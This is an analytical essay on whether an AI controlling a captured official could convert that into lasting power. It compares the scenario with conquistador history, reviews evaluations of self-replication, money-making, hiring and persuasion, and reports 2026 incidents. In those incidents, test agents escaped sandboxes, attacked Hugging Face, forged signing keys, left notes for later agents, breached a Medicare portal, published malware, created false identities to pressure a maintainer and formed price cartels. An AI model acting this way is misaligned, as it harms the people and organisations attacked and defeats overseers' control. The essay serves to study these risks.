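In the discussion below his predictions, Kokotajlo answered a reader who objected that the Spaniards took centuries to control most of the population. He said that a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst comes much later. He called the time before that the people's "window of opportunity". This window for resistance can stay open long after a captor has gained or lost a puppet. The Mexica's window was still open in June 1520, when they drove the Spaniards out. In Peru it perhaps closed in 1537, when Manco failed to retake Cuzco, more than three and a half years after Atahualpa's captivity had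 ended. For a brief period of puppet rule to be enough, an AI would have to end people's chance to resist before they stopped obeying its official, or soon afterwards.

### The captors nobody remembers

Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that he had picked convenient cases. He thought three conquerors from one small part of Europe within a few decades were too many to be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there were no others of that size there that the conquistadors could have failed to conquer. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted from the other two conquerors that someone like him would exist, and then went looking.

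The prediction deserves some credit, but a search for a third successful conqueror was unlikely to find a failed one. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. The reader who criticised his choice of book told him to look at the Maya, whom the Spaniards found much harder to subdue, and at Japan and China, where the Portuguese achieved very little.

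Hernando de Soto is a better test, because he tried to rule through captives. He had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca and met Atahualpa there. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and marched through what is now the southeastern United States, seizing one chief after another so that their people would supply food and porters. In October 1540 a captive chief named Tascalusa led him to the fortified town of Mabila, where warriors were hiding in the houses. The Spaniards won the battle but lost most of their baggage. The expedition never founded a colony. De Soto died in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico.

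De Soto had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks explains much of Pizarro's success, and he captured far more rulers than Pizarro did. Each captured chief's authority got him supplies for a while, but only within that chief's territory, and he had no port or settlement where he could accumulate what he took. Historians have studied his expedition closely, but writers on AI rarely mention it alongside those of Cortés and Pizarro.

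Suppose captors tried to turn a ruler's obedience into lasting power 100 times and succeeded 10 times. If every success became famous but only one failure in nine did, a reader would know of ten successes and ten failures, and might estimate the chance of success at a half when it was a tenth. Including the failures of Esen, Kapp and Yoon corrects this bias only a little, because people remember those failures for their drama.

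Selection can also work the other way. An adviser who quietly controlled a weak king for twenty years and left his own family rich may appear in the records only as a loyal servant. Historians know about the captors who chained emperors, but an AI would presumably try to resemble the adviser.

The conquests of Mexico and Peru are also not independent trials. Kokotajlo read that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before the conquest of Peru. If Cortés had died during the retreat from Tenochtitlan in 1520, Pizarro might never have attempted a similar conquest, and neither case would be in the literature.

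### Where an AI would be better placed

When Cortés marched to the coast in May 1520, he had to leave the capital to Alvarado, who carried out a massacre that helped start the revolt. An AI could leave a copy of itself in charge, with the same aims and judgement, while other copies tried to influence a finance minister, a general and the head of an electricity company. Forethought estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if the systems became as efficient as the human brain. An AI in hiding could presumably run far fewer, but a few hundred would still give it more deputies it could trust than any conquistador had.

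Copies would also share weaknesses. Once investigators had worked out how one copy deceived an official, they would know what to look for in every other ministry. The Spaniards quarrelled, but because they differed from one another, Cortés's enemies could not predict what Alvarado would do by watching Cortés.

An AI would also know much more at the start than Cortés did. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire, and he needed Moctezuma's guides and painters to find the mines and harbours. An AI trained on laws, maps, company accounts and government websites would already know how a ministry approves a payment and which firms own data centres. An official could add non-public details, such as security arrangements.

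Knowledge was one of the few things the Spaniards gained from Moctezuma's captivity and kept. An AI that already had most of the knowledge it needed would have an advantage, but the Mexican case would be less useful as a precedent. The AI would need to gain something else from its window of control, and Cortés kept little besides knowledge.

Orders and money also travel faster now. Atahualpa's porters needed forty days to carry treasure from Cuzco, whereas a bank can move a much larger sum in seconds. But news that an official is a puppet would travel just as fast. South Korea's president had to withdraw his declaration of martial law within six hours.

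It is less clear whether an AI or the humans it targeted would have the advantage in experience. Kokotajlo argues that the Spaniards had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. He later contrasted the Incas with the Japanese government of the 1850s, which learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming and kept its real ruler away from the commander. No AI has taken over a country, and officials can read about Moctezuma and about the risks of AI. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence could make up for an AI's lack of practice. An AI might also not need to lure anyone into an ambush, as the Spaniards did with the Inca emperor, because officials may already be using it to write their briefings.

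### Where an AI would be worse placed

Kokotajlo writes that the three conquerors more or less finished their work without support from home. He means that Spain and Portugal never sent anything close to their full strength. That is true, but the conquerors did not have to rely only on the forces they brought. Cortés took over Narváez's army, and Almagro reinforced Pizarro. More ships followed because other Spaniards also wanted gold, and nobody in Tenochtitlan or Cuzco could sail to Cuba or Panama to stop them.

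For an AI, the equivalent of those men and weapons would be chips and electricity, which would normally be inside the society it was opposing. The Mexica had to fight the Spaniards in the streets to expel them, whereas an electricity company can disconnect a building without a battle if it knows which one and nobody is guarding it. A data centre in a rival country would be more like an overseas base, but the AI would then depend on that country's government.

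A defeated army is easier to sustain than a computer. After they fled Tenochtitlan, the surviving Spaniards could eat maize and walk to Tlaxcala. A chip needs steady power, cooling and eventually a replacement, which only a few factories in the world can make. An AI that fled would have to find all three again.

Modern offices also have successors. In the United States, the vice president takes over if the president dies or resigns. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president can also take over the president's powers if he and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to do his job. *cortes ai risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an AI too weak to dominate the world seizes a summit of world leaders and forces them to surrender. The leaders' deputies would still be at home, and would have good reason to refuse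 orders from the summit, as Chinese commanders refused orders from their captive emperor.

Rules of succession work much less well against a secret puppet, since nobody replaces an official who seems to be doing his job. An AI that could influence many officials at once might also gain influence over the deputy before he takes over. The East India Company chose each new ruler in Bengal. An AI would find this harder in a country where voters or a parliament choose, though it might try to influence them.

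Finally, Cortés found peoples who already hated the Mexica and had their own armies. The LessWrong essay suggests that the first AI systems to attempt a takeover might also need human collaborators, especially if they were racing other AI systems. It offers would-be collaborators some encouragement by arguing that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. As Kokotajlo remembers it, the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Both accounts have some support, because Tlaxcala received privileges that other cities lacked but also ended up under Spanish rule. People who know this history might therefore ask an AI to pay them in advance.

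The essay acknowledges that its comparison rests on several assumptions: AI alignment has failed, several AI systems with different interests are competing, some of them expect to fall behind, and none has suddenly leapt far ahead of the others. If one system did make such a leap, it might not need allies or a captive, and we could learn little about it from the conquistadors.

### When machines replace the people who could refuse

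The Mexica stopped obeying Moctezuma, Berlin's civil servants would not work for Kapp, and many South Korean soldiers were slow to act against the National Assembly. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups argues that automation could remove such refusals. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 but notes that mature democracies rarely have them, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be as well. A leader whose soldiers and officials were machines built to obey him would not need to persuade anyone to cooperate.

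One of the report's scenarios shows how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. A government hurries to replace soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, so their designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations.

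Forethought writes about human plotters, chiefly heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and discusses misaligned AI only briefly. People might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share their aims, and the coup might succeed until the systems seized power for themselves. The plotters would then have served much the same purpose as a puppet, because they would have put the AI systems in charge of weapons and offices before losing control of the systems.

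The argument also applies to an AI that controls a president who never planned a coup. If robots obey any order that carries the president's authorisation, the AI can command them through him without persuading any soldiers. The robots would keep obeying even if the AI's control over him were exposed, unless someone had designed them to respond to that exposure.

But machines that obey an office could also make the window end more abruptly. People kept bringing Moctezuma food after they had stopped respecting him, whereas robots that took orders from the lawful president would switch to his successor as soon as the successor had the right credentials. So an AI would have reason to use the window to change whom the robots obeyed. That might take hours or days, while building an army would take years, and the AI would still have the robots after the president fell. No historical captor had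 this opportunity, and it is probably the best argument that a brief period of control could be enough.

Forethought's proposed safeguards would make it much harder for an AI to turn brief control of a puppet into independent power. They include dividing command among several officials, buying military AI from several suppliers, and fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. Forethought also proposes training AI systems to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. If that training worked, an automated force might refuse a puppet's illegal orders more reliably than frightened soldiers would, although it would still carry out the legal ones.

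How much this matters depends on how far automation has gone. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the dangers it described required AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. AI systems have improved quickly since then, but loyal machines would replace soldiers only if governments deployed them. In 2026 people still make up nearly all of the world's armies and civil services, so a captor would still face the refusals that defeated Kapp. That protection could weaken well before automation is complete. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a few automated units near a capital might matter more than thousands of soldiers elsewhere who could still refuse.

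## Experiments on AI systems acquiring money, computing power and human help

While people still staff ministries and armies, an AI that controlled an official would need fairly ordinary skills to gain anything lasting from him. It would have to obtain and use computing power, manage money for months, and persuade or hire people. Researchers have tested all of these skills, mostly separately, and AI systems' scores have risen quickly.

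None of the experiments below tests the puppet argument directly. In a direct test, researchers would give an AI control of a minister in a simulated government, let it acquire what it could for a few weeks, and then have a second team expose the minister and try to recover everything. The experiments below may understate what an AI could obtain, because they don't give it an official who can order others to help. They may also overstate what it could keep, since nobody investigates the AI afterwards.

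### Copies and computing power

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures skills that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. The AI has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep its access to them. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

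The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures measure whether models can do the tasks, not whether they would try to copy themselves unprompted, which the Institute had not seen any model do.

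These experiments also test tasks separately, whereas an AI seeking independent power would have to complete them all in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of the four stages, it would have about a 13% chance of getting through all four on its first attempt. In practice, the strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

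A puppet official could help most at the stages where models already do well. He could waive an identity check, or order a company to hand over a model's weights and some server space. If his help made the first two stages certain, the chance of completing all four would rise from 13% to 36%, with all remaining failures in the last two. He could also order a hosting company to leave the AI's account alone, but that protection would end when he lost office.

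The AI Security Institute thought that the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions, because the Institute's test tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, argues that earlier experiments often ignore whether a copy persists and give too little attention to limits such as computing power and the money to buy it. These omissions make the results least informative about retention. But models have improved considerably since summer 2025, and the Institute says it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

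Reviewers disagree about what the evidence shows. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously, and the 2025 paper by Black and colleagues that introduced RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. One paper tested many separate tasks, while the other tested fewer but more complete scenarios. Neither showed an AI replicating for long without human help while also having to find resources and avoid detection, and the review calls the remaining gap "substantial".

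*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) claims that models can now do more of the sequence in a single run. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a freely downloadable model copied itself in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. A captured official could provide such access by ordering a department to open its systems, though investigators would search those systems first.

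Even a low success rate might be enough, since only one copy has to survive. But that depends on how often a failed attempt alerts somebody, which these success rates do not measure.

### Simulated businesses

The ability to make money is easier to measure. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put AI agents (systems that can take many actions in a row towards a goal) in charge of a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, managed the machine competently in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees. A model that could lose track of its business like this would have been very unlikely to sustain a secret scheme for months.

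The current version is harder, but models do much better at it. According to the TechFeed news site, each agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page adds that suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

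In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard for *Vending-Bench 2*, a test built by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, with about $15,515. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The best score had nearly doubled in about seven months. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much as Astra.

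Results depend heavily on the kind of business. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents run a network of vending machines, where stock in a shared warehouse can't be sold until someone makes a paid visit to load it into the machines. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple set of fixed rules for ordering stock.

Weaker models tend to lose money by trusting people too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had gone out of business and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each, according to Futurism. Stronger models behave more ruthlessly. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with the agents running rival machines. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds.

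An AI that deceives its trading partners might acquire assets faster, but a customer who never received a refund can dispute the payment, and a cheated supplier can sue. The simulation ends after a year and counts the whole account balance, including money that other people have a good claim to.

Competition also reduces earnings. In July 2026 Andon Labs had three agents compete at the same location. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Sol and Opus 5 had each earned thousands of dollars more when operating there alone. This was only one round, but an AI investing stolen or borrowed money would also face competitors.

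### Real businesses

AI agents have had more trouble with real customers. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop lost money at first. Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into steep discounts.

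The second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the organisers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can say which helped.

In another trial, at the Wall Street Journal's offices in December 2025, one agent ran a kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 and a second acted as chief executive. The business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

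The reporters are the closest example in these experiments of people trying to take an AI's assets. They talked to it until it gave them everything, without getting a court order or cutting off its electricity. A 2026 model would probably resist for longer, but investigators would have much stronger methods than conversation.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including one that sells same-day funeral programmes, had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503. These losses are tiny, and new businesses often lose money at first. Still, a model that can multiply $500 thirtyfold in a simulation may struggle to find real customers.

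AI agents are also getting easier access to money. The AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, while many earlier tools only let them read data.

Business tests are most useful for judging how an AI would manage after its puppet lost power. It would then have to pay for computing power and electricity out of whatever money it had left and whatever it could earn, while customers and suppliers tried to cheat it. The tests are a poor guide to how much money an AI could get from a puppet still in office, because a finance minister can approve far more with one signature than a vending machine earns.

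### Employing and hiring people

Andon Labs has also put an AI agent in charge of a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which is based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the shop's stock, decor and logo. It also advertised for staff online, interviewed applicants and hired two of them.

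SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants at the outset that an AI would be their only boss. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, although it persuaded one employee to come in at the last minute. People from Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes had trouble with.

By September, Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a report from the news site SFGATE that Slashdot relayed. The founders had said from the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. GPT-6 Astra's winning balance from a simulated year would pay the shop's rent for two months.

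Of the AIs in these experiments, Luna came closest to holding captured authority, except that its backers lent it their authority knowingly. Applicants took the job because a real company, with a lease and a bank account, backed the offer. That support let an AI that could not sign a lease open a staffed shop. But Luna acquired nothing of its own. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so if it switched Luna off, the company would keep the shop, and the employees would presumably take instructions from whoever replaced Luna.

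Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Stockholm, where it gave an agent called Mona a café's lease, a budget and full authority over the café's operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café's first two weeks much more favorably than SFGATE described the shop. Curiosity about an AI manager may explain some of the early trade. The café also depended on Andon Labs in the same way the shop did.

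An AI without a company behind it could try hiring strangers for single jobs. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, calls this kind of hiring "under-researched" and mentions listings for taking a photograph, attending a meeting in person, tasting a food product and inspecting a high school in Haiti.

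Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. About a third (99) came through software channels and the rest through the ordinary web page. People can use the software channels too, so AI agents may not have posted all, or any, of the 99. One account, called Clawdia, asked for an urgent physical delivery in a way that looked like an AI acting alone, but the researchers could not rule out a human behind it. Workers could not tell whether a poster was an AI either, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings.

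The 303 jobs, with median pay of $25 per worker, attracted nearly 51,000 applications, but far fewer people seem to have done any work. The jobs had room for 12,049 workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown suggests that only about 295 of those places had been taken. They also write that 97% of the jobs were at least partly filled, but their own table contradicts this. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, 35 of which listed no worker. One of the researchers did a small task as a trial and never got paid.

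Most of the work was not physical, since people could do about 92% of the jobs from anywhere. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites the study as evidence of both automated use and real abuse of the site, but calls for replication on other platforms and over a longer period before anyone generalises from it.

Even a busy market of this kind would cover only part of what an AI needs. Somebody might deliver a parcel for $25 without asking what was in it, but running a data centre takes trained staff who come back every day, even after learning that the police are looking for their employer. A captured official could assign such people to the AI at once, since they already work for the state and have access to the facilities. However, they would be loyal to his office, and his successor could withdraw them.

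### Persuasion

The most careful of these experiments are on persuasion, which an AI might need both to influence an official and to win allies who would stay after he lost power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 British participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

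The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, changed people's views more than any group of human persuaders did. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
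| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

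The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as much as true ones.

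An AI that already wrote a minister's briefings could supply that volume of text every day. But a minister has advisers who check claims, opponents who argue back, and more at stake than a survey participant. He may also not read 294-word messages from a stranger, whereas these participants had agreed to a conversation and received payment for it. The researchers point out that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

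In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. But the difference between them was about 15 pence, which is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over a data centre or risk prison.

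Unlike the other experimenters, Hackenburg and colleagues checked months later how much of the effect was left. They contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the original experiment. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, although nobody had tried to reverse it. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

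If officials and allies forget at the same rate, a single round of persuasion would not give an AI dependable supporters for long after the window closed. The AI could keep talking to them while it still had access, but the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last. If the AI were exposed, its support would probably decline faster, since people would learn who had been persuading them and why.

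Unlike the effect on opinions, the effect on donations did not clearly last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give significantly more of it than the comparison group. The charity presumably still had the first donations. An AI would therefore do better to use brief influence to get a payment or a signature than to rely on continued goodwill. However, a well-known charity can easily keep a few pence that no donor wants back.

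## Real incidents: what AI agents took and how long they kept it

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several companies and government agencies, usually while trying to finish a task that somebody had set them. They took passwords, access tokens and signing keys rather than capturing officials. A computer accepts commands from anyone who presents the right key, much as people in 1519 obeyed whoever carried Moctezuma's seal. A company that cancels a stolen key is acting like the Ming court when it replaced its captive emperor. The incidents therefore give rough estimates of how long people took to notice and what the agents still held after people responded, neither of which the experiments measured.

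### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out through Artifactory, a shared internal server that let them fetch software packages.

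According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began misusing the server in May, when they started leaving notes for each other there. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to become administrators of the server, and one of them created a permanent user account. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents kept their access until 5 July, when responders investigating a crash found the account. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

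By the following day, agents had found a new way to leave notes, by writing them into folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the first message board was in use. OpenAI's clean-up removed the account and the old messages, but it could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

On 9 July an agent got through to the public internet, and on 10 July another found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. On 11 July agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files and then run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of first running code on one machine, the agents had administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for its cloud accounts and internal network.

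OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine more than a thousand transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the three researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had worked out how to forge the secret code that counted as a correct answer, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

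With that motive, the agents had little reason to keep the servers for long. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think the lack of useful results also contributed to the fall. The agents kept very little, but this is weak evidence that the company could have taken everything back from agents that wanted to stay.

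Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection came no more than five days after agents first got into its production systems. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

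OpenAI needed longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that had turned up in an investigation of OpenAI's servers. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

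### A key that later agents found

On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found what the attack had left in Artifactory's storage: an encrypted signing key, what they needed to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials. They made themselves administrators again, then took control of a group of servers in OpenAI's cloud. Nobody had kept an account open for them, but the key let them create new administrators whenever they wanted.

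The East India Company had the same advantage in Bengal, where it could appoint the next nawab. The key also complicates the idea of retention, because the agents that stole it could no longer use it once their runs ended, and another model's agents benefited.

OpenAI noticed unusual activity on the same day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole group of servers. The agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure for about a day. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that they had taken over "a big chunk" of it, but OpenAI still had the buildings, the electricity and the staff who could wipe the machines.

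### Intrusions that the victims missed

The agents at Hugging Face made thousands of attempts in a few days. A quieter intrusion in Australia lasted much longer without anyone noticing. In June an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it could not get the figures normally, it found a flaw in the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened internal files. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that the agent did not reach individual patients' records.

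Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, 84 days later, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents, reports that OpenAI had discovered the access by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the access and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Nobody found any sign that the agent still had access.

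Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with a parliamentary committee's suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion by itself. OpenAI found it by reviewing records of what its models had done. An AI running on its own machines would leave no such records with its developer, so it might go undiscovered for much longer.

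Anthropic's models also broke into the systems of three real organisations during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found six runs with such break-ins. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. When Anthropic contacted the organisations, neither of the two it could reach had detected anything.

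Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test, the models could reach the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it concluded the same.

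A third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public website for programs written in Python. It first needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems.

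This is a small example of conversion. The package worked because people and programs trusted PyPI. It lost that trust within an hour, but the model had already used that trust to get passwords that would work without the package. The security company could still cancel those passwords as soon as it knew what had happened.

### The maintainer who refused

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in late July during a cybersecurity exercise. The institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs covered, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

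One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer still refused to approve the change.

The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. The episode lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left.

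AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful. A captured official could make such care less effective. The maintainer had no superior who could order him to approve the code, but a ministry employee has one and might lose his job for refusing.

### How long, and how much was left

The table gives the time from the first known access until somebody noticed, and what remained useful to agents after people had responded.

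| Incident | Time until somebody noticed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | 1 day, but the agents kept access for 9 | Perhaps habits learned in training |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI to trace it | No known access to Hugging Face, but a key to OpenAI's server |
| OpenAI's cloud servers, 19 July | Same day | Nothing known after the rebuild |
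| Medicare portal, from 18 June | Up to 55 days for OpenAI, 84 until it told the government | No continuing access found |
| Three organisations, from April | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Copied data and credentials, but no known further use |
| AISI's exercise, from 25 July | About 3 days | Accounts that later agents used until their removal |

People quickly noticed agents that crashed a server, scanned a network or sent data through Tor, but took longer to notice an agent that read some files and left. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably limit itself to quiet actions like reading files, but it would then acquire less. The longest of these periods is only about half the eight months assumed for an average puppet in the earlier model, though the agents were not trying to stay anywhere for eight months.

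The agents used other people's machines, the lowest degree of independence, for hours or days at a time. None of these investigations found an agent that had built up lasting resources of its own. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the company in these incidents. The Hindustan Times article describes a later case, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly forward outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

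Information that another agent could use, such as a key in a storage folder or a password with instructions, lasted best. Cortés's men also kept their knowledge, but they had to survive to use it, whereas an agent can leave a note for a successor that does not yet exist.

### How the developers responded

All three organisations stopped work quickly once they understood what had happened. AISI ended the runs and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and any models derived from it.

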